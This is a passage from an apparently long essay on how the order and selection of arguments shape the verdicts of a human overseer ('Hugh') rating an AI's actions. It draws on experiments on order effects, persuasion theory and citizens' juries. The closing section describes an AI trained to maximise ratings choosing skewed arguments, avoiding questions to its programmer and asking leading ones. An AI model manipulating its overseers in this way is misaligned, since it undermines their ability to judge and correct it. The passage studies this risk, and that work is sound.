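Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order also changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read the switch story first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the story second. This was the main evidence for a genuine ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense.

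The result did not replicate in 2015. Among philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the one from 2012. Among the other participants, the corresponding figures were 51 and 58 per cent, also the reverse of the prediction, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for it.

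The 2015 experiment differed from the 2012 one in that participants read the disaster stories before the question about principles, and half were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. They split almost evenly in both orders (22 of 40 against 14 of 26), but the group was too small to rule out a 16-point effect. In 2012, order affected the philosophers' views on double effect and on moral luck (whether someone deserves more blame when the same conduct happens to cause harm), but not on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. The non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

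The boxcar ratings can't replace this evidence. Participants rated the first story before seeing the second, so the ratings show only updating effects. There is therefore good evidence that order changes the judgements careful people give partway through, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they think once they have heard everything.

The choice of story had a clearer influence on the philosophers' principles than order did. One question asked whether harming one person face to face to help several others is better than, worse than or the same as doing so less directly. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32 per cent answered "better", compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. A selector could produce a shift like this through the choice of example alone.

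Some moral judgements seem not to depend on this kind of sequence. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes an experiment in which some participants answered detailed questions about a scenario before judging it and others answered them afterwards. The researchers found no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios. They suspect that people had already considered the same points on their own while deciding.

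### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model that could explain many of these effects. In the model, a person starts with some degree of belief and adjusts it as each new item arrives, by an amount that depends on the current strength of the belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a strong belief falls more than a weak one after negative information and rises less after positive information.

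In a simple version of the model, beliefs run from 0 to 1 and each item has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. The person updates as follows:

- After an item in favour: new belief = old belief + *s* × (1 − old belief)
- After an item against: new belief = old belief − *s* × old belief

Suppose Hugh starts at 0.5 on whether to approve a dam. He hears one argument for it and one against, each with a strength of 0.5.

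| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The argument against the dam halves Hugh's current belief, which lowers it by 0.375 if he has just heard the case in favour and by 0.25 if he hasn't. The argument in favour halves his doubt, which is greater after he hears the case against. The second argument therefore has the larger effect in either order, which is a recency effect. A Bayesian reasoner who gave the two arguments equal and opposite weight would end at 0.5 in both orders.

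In this version, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the two opposing arguments' strengths, whatever Hugh believed at first. Two arguments of strength 0.5 give a gap of 0.25, but two of strength 0.1 give only 0.01. If both arguments favour the dam, there is no gap, because each removes a fixed fraction of his remaining doubt, and multiplying the fractions in either order gives the same result. Order therefore matters most when Hugh hears strong arguments on both sides, which is also when someone would most want him to reflect.

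Experiments support this part of the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The recency effects remained significant even after training. Practice doesn't seem to prevent order effects either. In the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, and received feedback on each trial. Their judgements still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions.

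The effects of professional experience may depend on the kind of influence. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but the client's preferences did not. Inexperienced professionals were affected by the client's preferences but not by the order. An overseer who resists pressure from an interested party could still be sensitive to the order of arguments.

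In the model, order matters more in longer sequences. Suppose Hugh hears 24 arguments, as he could in four hours, and each has a strength of 0.1. Each new argument reduces the influence of all the earlier ones by 10 per cent, so the last argument counts about eleven times as much as the first. This assumes that Hugh stays equally responsive throughout. If he grew tired or his opinion hardened, later arguments would move him less and the early ones would keep more of their influence.

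### When the first item counts most

For short, simple tasks, the model predicts primacy (an advantage for whatever came first) if people give a single judgement at the end, and recency (an advantage for whatever came last) if they update their judgement after every item. For complex tasks, it predicts recency whether they judge once or after every item, because remembering and combining many items is hard, so people adjust their opinion as they go.

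Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested the last prediction with 159 people, who read about a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Those who judged the defendant after every piece showed a clear recency effect, putting the probability of guilt at 67 per cent on average when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 per cent when the defence's did. Other participants saw each side's evidence as a complete set and judged the defendant after each set. Order made no significant difference to their final judgements, contrary to the model's prediction for complex tasks.

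In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The results for the two orders then differed by only about five points, which was no longer significant. This suggests that judging the last few pieces one at a time produced much of the original effect, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a whole set build a single story from it, so the order of the sets matters less. Their results support asking Hugh for fewer interim ratings, but also show that an answer can be insensitive to order and still be inconsistent with the person's own estimates. Participants had estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if innocent. When the defence's evidence came last as a complete set, these estimates implied a 63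 per cent probability of guilt on average, but participants gave 50 per cent. Those who judged each piece separately stayed closer to what their own estimates implied.

Results in the wider literature are mixed. Qiao and Lagnado cite several experiments on legal judgement that found primacy and more that found recency. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter based on a meta-analysis, concludes that order effects probably depend on the amount and type of information, whether people have to rely on memory, and whether they are accountable for their judgements. It also argues that the results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. The model still helps explain how recency can arise, but a designer can't use it to calculate which order would be neutral for Hugh.

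### Averages can hide a few very sensitive people

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they don't show whether everyone shifts a little or a few people shift a lot. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave each participant equivalent evidence in several orders. Participants had to work out which of two decks, one mostly blue and one mostly orange, a computer had picked. They saw four cards from the chosen deck, drawn one at a time with replacement, and stated the probability of each deck after every card. Earlier cards stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

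Suppose 60 per cent of the cards in the mostly blue deck are blue, and the same share of the other deck is orange. Three blue cards and one orange card, in any order, then make the mostly blue deck about 69 per cent likely. Participants' answers averaged 68.7 per cent, but they were about 10 points lower when the orange card came last than when it came second or third.

A minority of participants accounted for most of this gap. Sarnoff used a statistical model to sort participants by their patterns of answers. It put 14 of 47 people (30 per cent) in the order-dependent group, and 11 of 48 (23 per cent) when the decks were 80 per cent one colour. Across the sequences Sarnoff compared, these people's beliefs were between 25 and 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last. They often ended up favouring one deck even though most of the cards pointed to the other. The majority showed no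 order effect in almost all cases.

People who overreacted after three cards also tended to overreact after four. This suggests that order-dependence is partly a personal trait, at least within this task, so a designer might be able to screen overseers for it. The screening would need to use moral arguments, because someone who is steady with coloured cards may still change their mind about the boxcar when the stories come in a different order.

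The overreaction was also brief. If one more blue card followed the orange one, the order-dependent participants returned to within a few points of the correct answer. A conflicting item therefore had a large effect only when it was the last thing they saw. If Hugh were like them, his verdict would depend heavily on what he heard just before giving it.

Sarnoff also found a more widespread problem, which affected even the majority whose answers didn't depend on order. A Bayesian who is 70 per cent confident should respond to a new card in the same way whether they reached 70 per cent by drawing cards or started from a stated probability of 70 per cent. Participants' beliefs were instead more extreme when they had built them up card by card, sometimes by as much as 15 points. A designer who divided a long reflection among several copies of Hugh, each starting from a summary of the last copy's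 confidence, might therefore get a different verdict from one Hugh who heard everything himself.

### From minutes to months

All of these tasks were short. Even the philosophers in the reflection group typically spent less than two minutes on each story, and Qiao and Lagnado's participants finished a criminal case in about nine minutes. But tasks this short can still show that some proposed safeguards are not enough. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, knowing the material, having studied ethics, having heard of framing effects and pausing to consider alternatives did not remove the effects. Being clever and careful is therefore not enough reason to expect Hugh to be immune.

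The length of Hugh's reflection might be such a reason, because over several months he could go back to earlier arguments, compare his answers and notice that he had judged similar cases differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not invite their participants to do any of this. Another week of reading could also remove an effect that disappears after one more card.

But more time could make an early difference grow. Suppose one copy of Hugh hears the case for a dam first and starts to favour it. He might spend the next month asking about turbines and electricity prices, while a copy who heard the objections first asks about the villages the reservoir would flood. The two copies would then know different things, and hearing the same opening arguments would no longer lead them to agree. These experiments couldn't detect this path dependence, because the experimenters decided what everyone read.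 Hugh would also have to rely on memory far more than Sarnoff's participants, who could see every card.

We therefore can't apply these effect sizes directly to Hugh. We can't infer how far one person would move after months of thought, or even in which direction, from a 21-point shift in how many people rate two stories alike. In a more relevant experiment, two groups would get the same arguments in different orders over several weeks and could revisit the material. They would give a verdict only at the end, then again a month later.

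Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results, but still suspect that people with enough expertise would give steady answers. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, to change her answer because the stories came in a different order. Someone who has thought about one question for years is probably the nearest real equivalent to Hugh at the end of a long reflection. But a steady answer at that point wouldn't show that order had never mattered, because a philosopher may have settled on a view because of the cases they happened to read first and defended it ever since.

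## Drawing up the pool of arguments

The cases a philosopher never reads can shape their view as much as the ones they read first. A designer who suspects that one order misled Hugh can try another, but reordering won't add an argument that was left out of the pool. Hugh may not be able to tell from the arguments he does hear that the missing one exists.

### Steering by omission

Suppose ten independent arguments bear on whether a dam is a good idea, five for it and five against. Hugh starts out 50 per cent confident that it is. Each argument for the dam doubles his odds, and each argument against it halves them. If he hears all ten, they cancel out and he ends at 50 per cent. If he hears four for and one against, his odds rise to 8:1, or about 89 per cent. Every statement he heard was true, and the order of the five made no difference.

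A selector who left out all the objections would get him to 97 per cent. Including one objection therefore lowers that figure by only eight points and makes the selection look much fairer.

Chance can produce the same result. If Hugh has time for five of the ten arguments and a computer draws them at random, there are 252 possible draws. In 200 of them he hears three arguments on one side and two on the other, and finishes at 67 or 33 per cent. In the other 52, about one in five, the split is at least four to one, and he finishes at 89 per cent or more, or at 11 per cent or less.

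Hugh can partly protect himself if he knows how the selector chose. Suppose he knows that the selector wants the dam and will show him four arguments for it and one against whenever the pool allows. He should then ask how often the pool would allow this if the dam were a bad idea. Suppose each of the ten arguments has a two-in-three chance of favouring the dam if it is a good idea and a one-in-three chance if it is a bad one, so that a single argument should double or halve Hugh's odds. The selector could then find four arguments for and one against about 96 per cent of the time if the dam is a good idea, and about 44 per cent of the time if it isn't. Seeing the selection should therefore multiply Hugh's odds by only about 2.2, which takes him to 69 per cent instead of 89.

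That removes about half of the error. Hugh can't remove the rest by reasoning, because he doesn't know that this pool was evenly split, and 69 per cent is the right answer on average across all the pools that would have allowed the same selection. Someone would have to tell him how many arguments the pool held on each side. He also has to be right about the selector's rule. If a random draw happened to produce four arguments for the dam and one against, 89 per cent would be the correct response, but Hugh would wrongly stop at 69 if he suspected that a lobbyist had chosen them.

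This correction helps less on moral questions. The calculation works because Hugh knows in advance how an unheard argument would change his odds, and he can't know that about a moral argument he has never heard. If he learns that a lobbyist withheld some objections, he should become less confident, but he can't tell whether one of them would have made him reject the dam. He also may not lower his confidence by the right amount, just as knowing about framing effects didn't protect the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested from them.

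### What counts as relevant

Philosophers who define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed have faced a version of the designer's task. Richard Brandt worked out a procedure for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt would test a desire by repeatedly confronting the person with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. A desire that survives counts as rational. Brandt excluded evaluative language, the prestige of any speaker, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in values along with the facts.

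Most of these exclusions could apply to Hugh's pool, but the ban on evaluative language would be too strict. Brandt could do without words such as "good" because he wanted to replace talk of goodness with talk of rational desire. Hugh has to say how good an action is, and many of the arguments he needs are about what is fair or cruel.

Brandt's procedure also has trouble with desires that facts can't change. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends and still can't stop drinking. If no further information would weaken the craving, it counts as rational under Brandt's test. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life might pass his test for this reason. Similarly, a pool that contains only facts, however complete, could fail to change a verdict that Hugh holds out of old habit.

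The word "relevant" causes a different problem. Adrian Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt has no standard for when someone has represented the alternatives adequately, so anything that didn't affect a choice counts as irrelevant to it. Suppose Hugh skims the figures on flooding because he is tired, and they make no impression. The figures would then count as irrelevant, and a designer who used Hugh's reactions to decide what belongs in the pool would drop them but keep a flattering introduction that put him in a generous mood.

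A better standard comes from a dispute over why these theories inform the person at all. The philosopher David Enoch pointed out that people check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct. He argued that people who think informed desires make things good, rather than merely track what is good, have no similar reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that information and experience give the person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares this with a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream, where the testers might cleanse the palate between flavours and vary their order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one.

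A designer could adopt Sobel's reason as a rule and admit anything that makes Hugh's picture of an option more accurate. The depth of the reservoir and a resident's account of leaving the valley would qualify, but the engineer's charm would not. The rule doesn't cover moral arguments like Singer's, which contain no new information about the suit or the child. The designer could require that such arguments give a reason that someone can state and Hugh can examine.

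### Duplicates and weak versions

The designer must also decide what counts as one argument. Suppose one of the five objections to the dam enters the pool three times, as points about flooded villages, displaced families and lost homes. If Hugh treats these as separate, he hears seven objections and five arguments in favour, and his confidence falls from 50 per cent to 20. Duplicates also distort a random draw, because an argument with three entries has three chances of being selected.

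Merging entries carries the opposite risk of losing a distinct argument. A complaint that the dam would destroy valuable houses and a complaint that it would force people out of them look alike, but compensation might answer the first and not the second. Two entries should stay separate if a successful reply to one wouldn't also answer the other.

Counting arguments doesn't measure their quality. Suppose Hugh hears two arguments for the dam that each multiply his odds by 4, and two weak objections that each reduce his odds by only a fifth. He finishes at about 91 per cent, even though the selection looks balanced. The obvious remedy is to include the strongest version of each argument, preferably in a form that people who believe it would accept as their own. Weak versions may still be worth including when they are widely believed. If Hugh already accepts a bad argument against dams, he needs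 to hear what is wrong with it, and he won't if the pool contains only a better argument for the same conclusion.

### Stories and experiences

A pool of written arguments leaves out much of what changes people's minds. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of choosing between two films. To choose well, a person needs to know how each film would affect them, and only someone who has seen both knows that. On this view, a fully informed person must have experienced all the lives open to them, not just have information about them.

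Brandt's demand for vividness was partly meant to bring facts home in this way, but he admitted that people can't keep every feature of every option in mind adequately, or even equally, at the same time. He advised, in a passage Piper quotes, getting the outcomes and their probabilities as vividly and equally in view as possible. In a 1988 paper on Brandt, the philosopher David Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that the representation affects how strongly they move a person. Hugh could learn about the displacement of 400 families from a number, a map or a film about one family. All three might be accurate and vivid, and there may be no fact about which is ideal, so whoever compiles the pool has to choose.

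An accurate story can still mislead about how common its events are. If one family in 400 lost everything and the selector tells only that family's story, Hugh learns about the worst outcome but probably gets the wrong idea of the usual one. The selector could pair each story with figures showing how typical it is, or choose the families at random.

Adding experiences creates different difficulties. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that basing a person's good on fully informed preferences is unworkable. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern outlines his argument and distinguishes two ways someone could get to know several possible lives from the inside. They could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then they would enter the later ones knowing too much to experience them as an ordinary person would. Or they could forget each life before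 starting the next, but then their judgements from different lives might contradict one another.

Gwern replies that the argument works only if the informed person must never err, a standard that no way of making moral judgements meets. Rough comparisons may be good enough. This reply suits Hugh, who needs a rating for an action, not a perfect ranking of every possible life. But the problem with living in series recurs on a small scale whenever one story in the pool changes how he hears the next.

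Connie Rosati, another critic of these theories, worried about how experience changes the person who has it. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes someone who freely points out their friends' faults. A fully informed adviser would need empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, but a person without empathy may not care what such an adviser would want for them. Rosati also argued that someone able to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness would be too changeable to have a stable personality from which to prefer either. Norlin doesn't think Rosati showed that such an adviser is impossible, and suggests she might accept a theory that requires only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having.

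That limit seems sensible for Hugh's pool. If he would need a different personality to take in an experience, the verdict he then reaches may no longer be his. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) supports the wider theory, but philosophers disagree about it. A designer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because even someone who rejects informed preferences as a definition of what is good for a person might accept them as a guide to what Hugh would approve.

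### Ideas that capture people

Some material might change Hugh so much that a designer would hesitate to include it in the pool. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say it had shown them a more compelling way to live.

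He also describes a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to see their time in it as the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals of the same kind that travel, fine food and romantic love produce. Someone who currently cares more about other things could regard this change as an addiction, or as a discovery of how good the experience really is.

To tell legitimate persuasion from mind-hacking, Carlsmith considers the criterion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator called Bob can convince people of anything, his success in convincing them of a particular claim doesn't support that claim. A designer could test for this by predicting what would happen if Bob argued for the dam to one copy of Hugh and against it to another. If Bob would convince both copies, his persuasiveness comes from his delivery rather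 than the content of his arguments.

Brandt's own method might fail such a test. Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that repeated representation could decondition desires in general. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repetition would actually diminish it. Piper replies that "would actually" is just as hypothetical as "would conceivably", because the person hasn't gone through the procedure. For Hugh, the danger is that hearing about flooded villages fifty times might wear down his enthusiasm for dams much as hearing about concrete fifty times would.

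The criterion also rules out too much. As Carlsmith points out, people become attached to their hometowns and families by a process that would have attached them to a different town or family if they had grown up elsewhere. Few people would want their idealised self to stop loving their family for that reason. The usual explanation of what is wrong with Bob's methods is that they don't reliably lead to the truth, but that explanation doesn't work if there is no independent truth about values.

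The novel causes the opposite problem. If it works because of its content, and no other message in the same style would have converted anyone, the criterion doesn't exclude it. If the novelist could have written an equally effective book in praise of altruism, the criterion would exclude both books, even though most altruists would be happy to read the one praising altruism.

Carlsmith also raises the more exotic possibility of an idea that is wrong in some sense but would take over every version of a person on their way to full information, whatever precautions they took. Trying several orders would not reveal the problem, because every order would end in the same place and the agreement would look like a sign that the procedure had worked.

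The fact that an idea would change Hugh's values can't be a sufficient reason to exclude it, since nobody would bother with a long reflection that could never change them. These cases do give some reason for exclusion, because if an idea captures Hugh, later arguments may not bring him back, and Arthur would act on the result. Leaving one book out of a large pool also seems a small loss. But an altruist who skips the novel remains an altruist because of the omission, just as Hugh ended up in favour of the dam because he never heard four of the objections. People whose values badly need to change could use the same excuse. A slaveholder in 1850 could have refused to read Frederick Douglass's autobiography because it might turn him into an abolitionist.

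Leaving the decision to Hugh raises a problem whether he decides now or after reflecting. If he decides now, his current opinions about how to reflect go unexamined, and Carlsmith notes that some people would choose a process that locked in their beliefs before they had learned much. If he decides after reflecting, he could approve of almost any process that had shaped him, just as someone brainwashed to care only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

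Shemmer's condition on advice from a fully informed self could help. The adviser must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, though the information only permits this and doesn't require it, and who then wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self could reasonably refuse.

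A copy of Hugh who had read the novel would have to explain to a copy who hadn't why egoism was right. If he can, his reasons can go into the pool and Hugh can assess them without the book. If he can only insist that one has to read it, the designer has some grounds for keeping the book out. This condition would also exclude some real insights, because a person who has nursed a dying parent may have learned something that no explanation conveys.

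Excluding a medium is easier to defend than excluding a conclusion. If the designer leaves out the bliss machine, the pool can still contain the best case for valuing pleasure above everything else, but leaving out every argument for that view would decide the question in advance. Where a disputed item might convey something that arguments can't, the designer could predict Hugh's verdict both with and without it. If the verdicts agree, leaving the item out made no difference. If they differ, the designer should report both. Even this trial could be dangerous with an idea that captures everyone who meets it, because the people who read the captured copy's defence of it might be captured too.

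### Briefing packs and witnesses

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries have to compile a pool of arguments for real people. In these mini-publics, a group of citizens, usually recruited by sampling, hears evidence on a policy question, discusses it and makes recommendations. Deliberative polls work similarly, except that the organisers survey participants before and after and report how their opinions changed. Participants typically receive a written briefing checked by an advisory group whose members hold differing views, and then question experts.

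Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied three juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland. The juries had 47 members in total and met in 2013 and 2014, each for two Saturdays a few weeks apart. A stewarding board chose the witnesses. Each jury heard a neutral witness who gave background information, two witnesses who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, took questions for about 20, and later answered outstanding questions in writing. Jurors took home a handbook that the organisers compiled from published sources under the board's supervision. No witnesses attended on the second Saturday, but two organisers could refer back to the evidence if jurors asked or if a misunderstanding was affecting the discussion.

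The board chose the witnesses, who largely decided what to say. Roberts and colleagues note that experts can cherry-pick data or misrepresent their opponents' work, so a fair list of speakers doesn't guarantee a fair set of arguments. In Involve's guidance on citizens' assemblies, the advisory group helps ensure that materials are accurate, comprehensive, balanced and unbiased. Sometimes an expert lead also advises on speakers and materials.

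Participants can help compile the pool. According to Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik in *The Experts the People Want*, the Dutch climate assembly of 2025 let its members decide, as far as possible, what information they received and which experts they heard. Roberts and colleagues rank witnesses identified by participants first among the ways to choose witnesses, and recommendations from the body that commissioned the process last. But people new to a subject may not know what they need to hear, and may pick witnesses who share their existing views. Another proposal would let anyone who wants to give evidence do so, which makes it harder to leave arguments out but brings back the problems of duplicates and limited time.

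There is fairly strong evidence that the pool matters, although how much is unclear. Roberts and colleagues cite research from 2003 and 2015 indicating that the information participants receive influences their opinions more than anything else in the process. Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that expert input affects what citizens recommend. The influence came partly from how experts framed the issue, and partly from participants deferring to authority or knowing less than the experts did. It was strongest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or the choice of experts lacked transparency or diversity. In assemblies with more time, competing experts and neutral facilitators, citizens were consistently able to reinterpret what the experts told them and reach their own judgements.

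These findings show that experts influence recommendations, which is what organisers invite them for. To measure how far a particular choice of witnesses steered a jury, researchers would need to give similar juries different witnesses and compare the results. The three wind farm juries don't allow this comparison because they all heard the same mix of two witnesses for, two against and one neutral.

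A two-against-two line-up is also fair only if the arguments are about evenly matched. Suppose the pool on a dam contained eight arguments for it, each doubling Hugh's odds, and two against, each halving them. Hugh would finish at about 98 per cent if he heard all ten, but at 50 per cent if he heard two from each side. Equal representation would then steer him as much as the lobbyist's selection did, this time towards indecision. If the organisers instead match the line-up to the true balance of the arguments, they have to judge that balance first, which is close to answering the question they convened the jury to consider.

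One safeguard is to publish how the pool was drawn up. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, 2022) reviewed 23 mini-publics and found that organisers took great care to recruit a representative group of citizens. It recommends that they also report openly how they identify and select expert witnesses. For Hugh, the equivalent would be a list of every item proposed for the pool, with the reasons for any rejections. He could then ask to hear an argument that the selector had left out, or at least allow for its absence.

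## Choosing who selects from the pool

Hugh has time for only some of the arguments, even if the designer publishes the pool and lets him ask for more, so someone has to pick them. Hugh could do it himself, or the designer could give the job to a neutral curator, to the AI whose actions Hugh is rating, or to opponents who each select for one side.

### Hugh or a curator

Hugh knows better than anyone which points already worry him and which he has never understood. He also has the best claim to choose, because the verdict is supposed to be his. But he can't tell whether an argument is worth ten minutes until he has heard it, so he would have to choose from titles or summaries, and whoever wrote those would have much of the selector's power. "Effects on the valley" would probably attract fewer requests than "Four hundred families lose their homes", though both could title the same argument.

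Hugh may also want things besides a correct verdict, such as finding out that he was right. If he asked only for arguments for the side he already favoured, his verdict would depend heavily on the opinions he started with, which the reflection was meant to examine.

A curator with no stake in the verdict could read the whole pool and spend far longer than Hugh deciding what matters. The stewarding boards of citizens' juries do something similar. However, such a curator may have little reason to search hard. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that compares one unbiased investigator with two opposed advocates. The employer can't see how much effort goes into gathering information, and can base pay only on the decision the employer makes. An investigator who finds a strong argument on each side may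 leave the decision unchanged, just like one who finds nothing, so the employer can't reward the extra work. An advocate who is paid for moving the decision one way has a reason to search. In the model, two advocates either produce more information or cost less to employ.

This problem is most serious while someone is still collecting arguments. Once the pool is complete, the curator's opinions are a greater concern. A curator who cares a little too much about rivers might bias every selection in the same direction without noticing, and anyone who wanted to influence Hugh would know to lobby the curator.

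### How to persuade a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a selector with a stake in the verdict can succeed without lying or exploiting Hugh's mistakes. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

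The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. The law then requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly. The judge reasons perfectly, and she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, it would implicate all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

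| | Investigation implicates them | Investigation clears them |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's decision | Convicts all 60 | Acquits all 40 |

Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. She gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation did not help her. It gave the prosecutor twice as many convictions as revealing the truth would have.

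A Bayesian's later beliefs, averaged across all possible results, must equal the belief she started with. Here the judge's belief in guilt ends at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages 30 per cent. The prosecutor can't change that average but can choose how the beliefs spread around it. The prosecutor loses nothing by making the judge certain of innocence in 40 cases, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and it allows her belief to reach the threshold in the other 60.

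Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a selector can gain in this way whenever the other person would not already do what the selector wants and a small change in belief would not alter their decision. A selector who wants the dam could commission a study of electricity output, which every good dam and many bad ones would pass, and never commission one on flooding. Requiring every result to be published would not help Hugh, because the selector steers him by choosing which questions are studied.

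Graded ratings offer only limited protection. If Hugh's rating equalled his confidence in the dam, no choice of studies could raise it on average, but the selector could still have a threshold to aim for. For example, if leaving the valley alone were always rated 0.49, Arthur would build the dam whenever its rating reached 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that bringing two parties' preferences closer can reduce how much they communicate, so a selector who shares more of Hugh's aims won't always tell him more.

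### When silence gives the selector away

The prosecutor has to report the results but doesn't know them in advance. A selector who has read the pool knows what is in it and can leave things out, but Hugh can draw conclusions from what is missing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews the theory of situations like this, where sellers try to influence buyers with information that buyers can verify.

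Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the seller can either prove the number or say nothing. If every seller said nothing, buyers would guess 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal it. Buyers would then know that silence meant 1, 2 or 3 and would guess 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal it too. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, so sellers with a 2 would also reveal it. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain, and buyers could treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom was among several who worked it out around 1980.

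By the same logic, if a selector who favours the dam shows Hugh no estimate of the flood risk, Hugh should assume the risk is as bad as it could be. A selector who expects this has a reason to show him any estimate below the worst case. But this works only if Hugh knows that an estimate exists, which way the selector leans and what the worst figure would be. He rarely knows as much about moral arguments. A selector might also avoid looking for objections, as some sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

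*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory in a laboratory game where senders knew a secret number from 1 to 5 and receivers guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders could stay silent but couldn't lie. They almost always revealed the highest numbers but often withheld middling ones. Receivers guessed too high after silence, so withholding a middling number paid off.

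The senders predicted the receivers' guesses correctly on average, although both came from the same population. People seem better at exploiting silence than at inferring what it means. Receivers improved when they got immediate feedback after every round. Without it they improved much more slowly, and when they also kept the same role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Hugh would always be a receiver, and on a moral question nobody could show him the correct answer afterwards.

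### The AI whose actions Hugh is rating

Arthur could be a very well-informed selector, because it could read the whole pool and already has to predict how Hugh will respond. But if Arthur's reward depends on Hugh's final rating, it has an incentive to choose whichever arguments raise that rating. If a balanced selection would lead Hugh to rate the dam 0.5 and a skewed one 0.9, an Arthur trained to maximise the rating would use the skewed selection, even if nobody had told it to favour dams.

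Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains how an AI that learns its values from people can come to prefer some of their possible answers to others. In his example, based on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard, an AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that morality requires baking people cakes and a 50 per cent chance that it requires killing them. The AI can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right before it acts.

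Suppose the AI predicts that the programmer will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give deaths half weight, so causing three is worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and might give up something else it valued to get the answer.

Armstrong notes that such an AI could also use subtler methods, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or asking leading questions. It could also choose between the lever and pushing versions of the trolley problem to get the answer it wanted to generalise from. The boxcar experiments suggest that this might work on philosophers too.

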